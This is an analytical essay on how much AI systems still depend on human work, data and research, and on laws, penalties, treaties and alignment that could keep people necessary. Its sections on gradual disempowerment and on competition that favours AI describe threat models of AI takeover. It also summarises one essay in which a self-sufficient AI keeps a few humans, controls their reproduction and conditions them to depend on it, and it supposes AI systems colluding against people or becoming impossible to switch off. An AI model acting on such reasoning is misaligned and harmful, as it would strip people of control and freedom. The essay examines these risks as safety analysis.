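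A law could keep people from selling their compute on bad terms by giving every citizen a share that can't be transferred. It wouldn't protect them from a government or an AI that ignored the law, and some oil-rich states already show how little a government may owe citizens whose work it doesn't need. AI still needs people to build, power and repair its hardware, which gives the owners one advantage that doesn't depend on the courts.

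## What AI systems still need from people, and how fast that is changing

If everyone stopped working tomorrow, power grids would probably fail within days, and the AI systems running on them would stop soon afterwards. AI systems currently depend on people most for this kind of physical work. They also learn from human writing and ratings, and people direct the research that improves them. These needs are shrinking at very different speeds.

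### Training data and feedback

Large language models first learn from text that people wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when the text comes from another model instead. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write similar text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Each generation lost some of the rarer material and added errors. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

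The models collapsed when the researchers discarded the original articles at each generation, but got only slightly worse when the researchers kept a tenth of them. These results don't establish, as some readers concluded, that AI will always need fresh human writing.

Later in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They analysed a simple statistical model that learns from its predecessors' output. If each generation sees only the previous one's output, the error after n generations is n times the original error. If each generation also keeps all the earlier data, including the real data, the error is at most

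1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original, which never exceeds about 1.64. After 100 generations the error is therefore 100 times the original in one case and about 1.6 times in the other. Experiments with language models, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

Synthetic text can even speed up training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) found that, with large amounts of data, models learned 5 to 10 times faster from a mixture of one-third model-rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text than from web text alone. Rephrased text by itself gave no such advantage.

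AI still needs human text, but developers already have an enormous amount of it and need new writing mainly to keep models up to date.

AI systems are also coming to need less feedback from people. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by solving problems whose answers a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the correct one, and for code it ran tests. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent without any human-written solutions during this training, though it had learned from human text beforehand. Where no program can check an answer, developers can use constitutional AI, in which a model grades the answers by applying principles that people still write.

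Companies pay for a great deal of human judgement. In October 2025 the recruitment company Mercor said it was paying more than $1.5 million a day to its contractors, many of them specialists who help to train AI. Demand is greatest where checking an answer takes expertise. Nobody knows how far AI systems could learn such work by trial and error. People will remain the best source of information about what they want, but an AI needs that information only if it acts to give people what they want.

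### Research and engineering

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, across Anthropic's AI research and development as a whole, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

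OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using about three agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' work.

All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share of the work, based on Slack messages and other internal records. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, doubts staff surveys in particular. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites its earlier research showing how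 hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. No newer measurement had replaced the 26 per cent figure by mid-October, when EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still used it.

Even accurate figures of this kind would not measure dependence. A machine that does 95 per cent of a job still produces nothing without people if the job can't be finished without the other 5 per cent. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra instead asks what would happen to a field if its people left, and sets three milestones:

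- Adequacy: machines could make at least some progress alone.
- Parity: losing the machines would slow the field more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: the field would progress faster without people, as in chess.

Cotra thinks AI research has probably not reached adequacy. If agents had to replace every researcher now, she expects they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she wouldn't be very surprised to be wrong. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. Other forecasts are close to hers. The forecasting group AI Futures reports that its member Daniel Kokotajlo expects the equivalent of parity for software engineering in mid-2028, when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI coding. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, thinks a model might train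 its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though the first to do so would be well below the most advanced. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows the work well but also has an interest in its success.

People still contribute to the research mainly by choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. Anthropic has some evidence that AI is improving at this too. In one project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

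In another test, Anthropic found 129 points where its researchers had chosen the wrong next step, then asked models to suggest a better one. Its best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and its best of April 2026 beat it 64 per cent of the time. Because the company selected for human mistakes and had Claude judge the answers, the test is better evidence of the trend than of who has better judgement.

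The need for researchers would protect few people even if it lasted. Only some thousands of people do this research, and an AI could value them without having any reason to care about everyone else. The need also matters only to an AI that acts to improve itself or produce a successor, because a trained model can run without researchers as long as it has electricity.

### Chips, power and repair

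*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the point at which AI systems would no longer need people for material support. A self-sufficient AI population could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. Robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centres, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips on them and build more robots. As supplies ran out, the systems would have to find new sources of energy and materials. They would also have to cope with pollution from their own factories and with rare dangers such as solar storms.

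Nobody has counted how many people do this work today. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics and self-driving cars, does not dispute it. They disagree much more about when AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years, and might happen within five. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

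Advanced chips may be the hardest thing for machines to make alone. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know, such as which settings stop a given machine from producing a certain fault, is not written down. Cotra replies that chip companies will profit from training AI on this knowledge. She also expects more capable systems to work out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments, doing them badly at first. Nobody has tested either prediction in a working chip factory.

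Power supply depends on people to build and run plants and to repair lines after storms. Solar panels and batteries are the most promising substitute for staffed power stations because they have few moving parts, but people still install and replace them. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many physical jobs while a person does the rest, such as unloading a self-driving lorry or crawling under a building to connect a cable. Workers also have to be on site, so someone in Taiwan can't free a jammed conveyor at a mine in Chile.

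General-purpose robots could in principle do all these remaining jobs. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing because the robots could do little useful work. Cotra suspects the robots mainly lack good enough control software. Lee thinks their hands are also too crude, and that they break down too often to be economical.

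Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots became very useful and demand surged at the end of 2027. Parts would limit production at first. Each humanoid needs about six planetary reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about three million reducers a year, enough for 500,000 robots. As suppliers expanded, manufacturers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that people run the factories and that robots don't speed up their own production.

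At 7.5 million robots a year, it would take four years to build enough to replace 30 million workers one for one, not counting breakdowns. It could take less time if the robots worked day and night. On these figures, robots' abilities are a bigger obstacle than their number, so AI systems could become self-sufficient in the 2030s, but only if robots become much better soon.

A fully automated economy could grow very quickly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculated how fast it could expand if it reinvested everything it made. He used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and added the robots and computers needed to replace workers. As a simplified example, suppose machines worth 100 produce 130 a year and use up 60 in materials and wear. That leaves 70 for new machines. If these start work as soon as they are finished,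 the stock doubles in about a year. For the real economy, Binder also found a doubling time of about a year, or somewhat under two after allowing for construction time.

Binder starts from the assumption that AI can do every kind of human work at a competitive cost, though he says that current systems are not close to this. He also expects a slow start. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and factories might hire more people during the first boom. People's ability to withhold their work could therefore be greatest just before machines replaced them.

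The economy could also grow fast while AI still depended on people. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so output could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. Binder thinks someone would probably automate the last task by then, but AI would need people until that happened.

For safety, how many people AI needs may matter more than when it stops needing any. Cotra argues that an AI needing tens of millions of workers would have to keep much of society going, but one needing only a few thousand could rely on people it had bribed or coerced. Most of humanity could lose the protection of being needed well before AI became self-sufficient.

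### Would any of these needs last for good?

Some writers suggest that even a self-sufficient AI might have reasons to keep people. The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody argues that people could be a backup, because a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse might disable machines but leave people unharmed and able to improvise repairs. A solar storm blacked out Quebec for about nine hours in 1989.

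Instead of relying on people as a backup, an AI could keep spare robots switched off in shielded stores, where they would need no food and could not rebel. The essay concedes that an advanced AI "doesn't truly need humans", and that people would at best supplement its own backup systems.

Suppose a disaster that disables the machines has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, and that keeping people raises the AI's chance of recovering from 90 to 95 per cent. People then reduce its yearly risk of permanent loss by

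0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005,

or one in 200,000. If the chance that those people would destroy the AI were any higher, it would be safer without them, even if they cost nothing to keep. The figures are invented, but they show that a backup against rare disasters has to be extremely trustworthy to be worth keeping.

According to the essay, an AI would keep as few people as possible. In an emergency, a few thousand could restart a generator or unpack some spare robots, but they could hardly rebuild a chip industry that now relies on millions. They would live comfortably but would not be free. The AI would control how many children they had and bring them up to find life without it unthinkable. But people who had lost too much independence would be useless in an emergency, the essay notes, so the AI would have to leave them able to think for themselves, though it would not have to give them a say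 in anything.

The caretaker argument is about ordinary maintenance. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades and that a cut finger heals, while no one knows how to manufacture a machine that repairs itself like this. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers can't build a bird. The human hand might similarly keep an advantage for some jobs, which is one reason Lee thinks full self-sufficiency may never come. But he also thinks enough intelligent AI would probably find a way eventually. Cotra adds that the solution may itself be biological, such as tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do, in which case AI would need living or lifelike material but not people.

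Caretakers would far outnumber backups. Lee thinks a society run by AI would need tens of millions of caretakers. But they might not need skill, because each could wear a camera and an earpiece and do as the AI instructed. He expects this to become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he doubts people would put up with it. Workers directed like this would be easy to replace, so they would have little bargaining power. The AI would need them to be healthy enough to do the job, but not free or well off.

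James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things help keep the Earth habitable, expected AI to give rise to electronic beings. In *Novacene* (2019), he argued that they would share people's interest in keeping the planet cool. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and life partly offsets the resulting warming by removing carbon dioxide from the air, so Lovelock thought that machines would need to preserve the living Earth.

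Plants and microbes probably cool the planet a lot by speeding up the breakdown of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. Schwartzman and Volk estimated in 1989 that the planet would be roughly 15 to 45°C warmer without this effect. But the process works over hundreds of thousands of years or more, and the Sun brightens by only about 1 per cent in 100 million years. An AI planning even a thousand years ahead could therefore ignore both.

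The AI would probably have to deal with its own heat first. People now use about 20 terawatts of power. Six doublings would raise this to about 1 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the climate noticeably if the energy came from nuclear plants or fossil fuels. That could take six to twelve years at Binder's growth rates, and forests can't remove this heat. The AI could use solar power instead, reflect sunlight with mirrors or particles, or move its computers into space.

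Even if Lovelock was right that machines would need organic life to keep the Earth cool, they would need forests, algae and microbes, not people, whose emissions are currently warming it. Lovelock did not claim that they would need people. He expected machines to regard people much as people regard plants, and thought that organic life would probably die out eventually.

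## Why dependence erodes, and what could preserve it

A machine that can do a person's job doesn't always replace that person, because switching may be expensive or illegal. How long AI will need people therefore depends on costs and rules as well as what machines can do.

### When a substitute wins

Suppose an organisation run by AI wants as much value as it can get and has no attachment to its workers. It will keep a human part as long as

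human's value − human's running cost ≥ substitute's value − substitute's running cost − switching cost − penalty.

The penalty is whatever someone charges for making the change, such as a fine or a tax.

A hypothetical technician does work worth 100 a year and costs 40 a year to employ, leaving her employer 60. A robot could do work of the same value for 20 a year, but installing it costs 30. It would therefore yield 100 − 20 − 30 = 50 in its first year, so the employer keeps the technician. If the robot's running cost fell to 5, it would yield 65 in that year, and the employer would replace her. A penalty of 10 for replacing her would reduce the robot's yield to 55, so she would keep her job.

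She could also lose her job even if the robot did not improve. If lack of practice reduced the value of her work to 85, she would yield 45, less than the original robot's 50.

A one-year comparison overstates the case for keeping the technician, because the organisation pays for installation once but saves on running costs every year. Even the original robot saves 20 a year, which recovers the installation cost of 30 in 18 months. The cheaper robot saves 35 a year and recovers it in about ten months, and a single penalty of 10 extends that only to about 14. To keep the technician permanently, someone would have to charge the organisation at least 35 every year for using the robot.

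An organisation that charged itself this penalty could stop whenever it liked. Customers could impose one by refusing to buy, and workers by striking, but only while the organisation needed them. Usually a government would have to impose it. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks since 1949, and Oregon had a similar ban for more than 70 years, until its legislature dropped most of it in 2023. Most drivers can work a pump as well as an attendant can, so only the law kept those jobs in place. Governments can evidently block a cheap substitute for generations, at least when the sums are small and customers can't easily buy elsewhere.

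### What competition adds

Even if most organisations keep their people, the few that don't may outgrow the rest. Suppose that 1 per cent of organisations work without people, and that the ratio of these to the others grows by 5 per cent a year. Starting from 1 to 99, they would make up half of all organisations after about 94 years. If the ratio grew by 50 per cent a year, this would take about 11 years.

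They would look marginal for much of that time. At the slower rate, they would still be only about 9 per cent of the total after 47 years. Their starting share matters much less than their growth rate. If a government closed nine-tenths of them at the outset, the rest would need about 17 years at the faster rate to reach half the total, only six years longer. Cutting their growth advantage from 50 to 5 per cent would delay them by more than 80 years.

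A real advantage would not stay constant for so long. Firms without people might make expensive mistakes that a person would have caught, and some customers might avoid those firms.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition of this kind could remove people without any AI intending it. He expects AI systems to meet the conditions for natural selection, and companies to copy whatever works best and drop human checks that slow it down.

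He raises his doubts about symbiosis in a proposal for defending people against dangerous AI, in which many AI systems could band together to restrain any one of them that sought power. Such a group might also collude against people, so he would keep it dependent on people. But people have little to offer an advanced AI. By contrast, the algae in reef corals get shelter and raw materials in return for as much as 90 per cent of the organic material they make.

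Hendrycks calls a human-AI symbiosis an "artificial imposition" because AI systems would work more efficiently without people, so keeping people would slow their spread. One option is to make their propagation depend on people, for example by programming them to function properly only if people are well. He thinks selection may eventually produce systems that get around this dependence, but that it could help until relations between people and AI settle down.

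Selection can get around an imposition only if some AI system lacks it and spreads faster as a result. If every system had the same imposition and nobody could remove it, there would be no version without it for selection to favour. But one careless developer, or one thief with a copy of the files, could supply such a version. Rainey instead expects selection to deepen dependence, because he starts with pairs that can reproduce only together. Today's AI systems are closer to Hendrycks's assumption, since anyone with the files can copy them.

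People still choose which AI models to copy, and this favours models that people like. Hendrycks accepts that people might keep this control permanently, though he thinks it unlikely by default. He also says that the pressure will be stronger if AI systems adapt quickly, vary widely and compete hard. His argument therefore does not establish that symbiosis must fail, because policy could weaken the pressure.

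### Institutions that serve people because they need them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to economies, states and cultures. The title refers to people losing influence step by step, without any AI seizing power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight. An institution that ruins its people therefore weakens itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

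Some of their evidence is economic. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 per cent. The economy produces what people want largely because people earn wages and spend them. If AI did the work, workers would no longer receive most of that money.

States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think these incentives helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Destructive ideologies have been limited in a similar way, because an ideology that killed off its believers would have nobody left to spread it.

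"Rentier states", which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens, are the closest thing to a test. Their governments have less need to bargain with the people and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to behave the same way.

The record of rentier states is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) tracks countries over long periods and finds that rising oil and mineral income did not generally make them less democratic. Institutions that already work well may survive when a state stops depending on its citizens' taxes. But an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and staff its army, so even the worst examples don't show what would happen if a state needed nobody.

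The Gulf states also show that being needed does not always lead to being well treated. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, yet they have far fewer rights than its citizens, whose labour matters much less. Foreign workers are easy to replace, and the rulers still want the citizens' loyalty.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state, which would no longer need its citizens' taxes but would control their income. Owning shares might not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost ground to entrepreneurs.

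Early signs could also be misleading. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by Korinek and Suh, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. People who expect automation can speed it up by no longer training for jobs they think will disappear. That lowers the human's value in the replacement test before a substitute is ready.

Critics dispute how likely and how bad this outcome is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that it is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. It also argues that people could deal with the problems as they emerged, whereas an AI takeover might not become apparent until it was too late to act.

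That last reply is reasonable if change is slow. Governments would have decades to respond to a growth advantage of 5 per cent a year, but at 50 per cent they might have only a few years between noticing the problem and losing the means to solve it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so the people most affected would have less and less power to object.

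*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is open to question, because people who had lost their jobs might strike, riot or elect a government that closed data centres, and any of these could slow AI down.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees about a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control and die out as a result. Neither his figure nor the essay's guess comes from a tested model. The central claim, that institutions treat people better when they need them, has some historical support, but nobody has measured how much of that treatment would last if institutions stopped needing people.

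### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training and releasing models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with their abilities. The pledge concerned dangerous capabilities, not AI's need for people, but it shows what can happen to a self-imposed limit when rivals don't adopt it too.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the limit always had an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency". A later version let it do so if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

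Anthropic dropped the general pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy still promised to delay highly capable models if Anthropic had a clear lead and could not make a strong case that it had contained the risk. It also promised a delay if all of Anthropic's competitors could make such a case and Anthropic could not yet match them. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

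The company's main reason was that if one developer paused and others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged in the policy that this had not yet happened. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

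Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says he mainly wanted to correct design flaws, and that binding promises about a fast-changing technology are harder to get right than he had thought. He doesn't think rivals would slow down if Anthropic did. He also fears that a company that paused before it could prove the danger would seem to be raising a false alarm.

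The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change to Anthropic's policy as a matter of trust and asks whether the company broke its promises. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with much of it. They think dropping a promise is more honest than leaving one in place that the company would not follow, and they note that Anthropic kept its safeguards and promised regular reports on risk. They still worry that other companies will weaken their policies without offering anything in return.

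In terms of the replacement test, the penalty for breaking the pledge was mostly embarrassment, which Anthropic could reduce by announcing a new policy and explaining why. It kept the safeguards that were manageable and gave up a promise that might have become very burdensome. This is only weak evidence that competition destroys such limits, since the pledge was conditional from the start and had never forced a pause. But the company gave it up before the situation it feared had arisen.

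### Making people expensive to replace

One way to preserve dependence is to build it in early, while people still design the systems. Engineers could plan power stations and chip factories around human hands and judgement, so that a later owner would have to rebuild them to do without people. Early choices can last a long time. Hendrycks gives the example of the internet, which began as an academic tool with little thought for security and is still insecure after decades of repairs. Many banks still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, because replacing them would be slow and risky.

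But a switching cost only delays a switch, as it did for the technician. AI may also reduce that cost. A system that can read and rewrite old programs makes it cheaper for a bank to leave COBOL, and a system that can design factories makes it cheaper to rebuild one. Even the dependence of cells on mitochondria, the deepest known in biology, was not always permanent, since one lineage eventually lost them.

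This approach also assumes that builders will accept worse designs now for protection that may matter only later. A firm that did so would be at a disadvantage from the start, so the law would probably have to require it. Humans can also come to depend on AI. Hendrycks expects some AI systems to embed themselves in power grids and finance, where people could not easily switch them off.

### Spreading the penalty among several enforcers

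A yearly penalty could hold back a cheap substitute for as long as someone kept charging it, and having several enforcers makes the penalty harder to abolish. Suppose a bank's charter, its licence and the law each require human approval, and each requirement has an independent 10 per cent chance of being permanently lost in any year. A single requirement would have a 65 per cent chance of being gone within ten years. The chance that all three would be gone is only 28 per cent, though it rises to 68 per cent after 20 years. For the protection to last much longer, the enforcers would have to restore lost requirements as well as defend existing ones.

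The calculation assumes that the three bodies decide independently. If one lobbying campaign could sway the shareholders, the regulator and parliament together, three requirements would give little more protection than one. Kulveit and colleagues think such common pressure is likely, because economic power can influence both law and culture.

One proposal is to limit what AI may do and own, and to tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. Its proponents expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it. For example, a company might keep a person in her post but have her rubber-stamp whatever the AI decides.

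A tax on replacing workers with machines also gives the government a reason to want the replacement to continue, because the tax raises nothing from workers who keep their jobs. If the government came to rely on that income, it might prefer a rate low enough for companies to keep replacing people. A penalty therefore works best when the enforcer doesn't need the money and is a person whom the AI can't also replace.

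### Agreement between countries

National rules don't prevent competition from abroad, because organisations without people could move to a country that allows them and outgrow the rest from there. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the countries where people have the least influence might have the most powerful economies.

Hendrycks is encouraged by treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and notes that cooperation has kept several countries from building nuclear bombs. A rule that preserved human roles would be harder to check. Inspectors can look for uranium and the plants that enrich it, but they would struggle to tell whether a company listens to its human managers or ignores them. Countries would also have to give up ordinary profits, rather than a weapon that most of them hope never to use.

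The calls in 2026 to slow AI development test whether rivals can agree on any limit that would set them back. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress and cooperating globally. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to only the first step and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. That step is probably the easiest of the three, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down.

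Governments did not go as far. According to the Associated Press, the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed later that month relied on the companies to police themselves. Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to talks on AI. By early October, the main rivals had agreed to some outside scrutiny and further discussion, but they had no binding agreement on pace. Such an agreement would slow the fall in the cost of substitutes for people and so give them longer to decide what to do, but it would not make AI need them.

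### AI systems that want the bond kept

Developers might also try to build AI systems that want people to remain necessary. Such a system would voluntarily turn down a cheaper substitute for them, and might help enforce the rules against others. This assumes that developers can give an AI a lasting aim, which is the alignment problem again.

If they could solve it completely, dependence would add little. An AI that cared about people might even want to end some kinds of dependence for their sake. For example, it might want to stop needing miners so that people no longer had to work in dangerous mines.

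Dependence is more useful if alignment is only partly successful. Suppose an AI could gain 6 by doing something that costs people 10.

- If its only restraint is a stake of 0.3 in people, it bears 3 of their loss and is still 3 ahead, so it goes ahead.
- If it doesn't need people but gives their payoff a weight of 0.25 and its own 0.75, it counts 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 for the action and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 against, so it goes ahead.
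- If it has both the stake and the concern, its own gain falls to 3. It counts 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 for the action and 2.5 against, and holds back.

An AI's stake in people and its concern for them can therefore work together where neither is enough alone. They also fail for different reasons. Cheaper robots can remove the stake without changing the concern, and a fault in training can remove the concern while the AI still depends on people.

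AI systems that wanted to keep the bond might still be unable to. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commenter writing on behalf of Kulveit and colleagues argues that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, those representatives might not solve collective action problems. The commenter gives the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. Cleverer diplomats might find a settlement, or they might race to make threats they could not take back. The commenter is unsure which would happen. In the competition example, a firm whose AI insisted on keeping people would still lose ground to one whose AI did not.

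### Whether erosion is inevitable

Dependence disappears when a substitute requires few enough resources, somebody is free to choose it, and no continuing penalty cancels the benefit of switching. It can last if any of these conditions fails. For example, most complex cells have no substitute for their mitochondria, and New Jersey's drivers still depend on petrol attendants because they aren't allowed to pump their own petrol.

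For AI, the first condition will probably hold for most work, though chip-making and repair may take decades. Companies are spending heavily on substitutes for human labour, and success in one industry tends to make the next substitute cheaper. Competition meets the second condition unless governments restrain it. Erosion is therefore likely by default but not inevitable, and its speed depends a good deal on policy.

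People have the most direct control over the third condition, but it gets harder to control as the saving grows. A penalty of 35 a year was enough to protect the technician. If the robot later did work worth 1,000 a year at the same running cost, protecting the technician would take a penalty of 935, and the owner would have about 27 times as much to gain from getting the law changed. People are in the best position to set up such penalties now, while AI still needs their work and they can refuse to do it.
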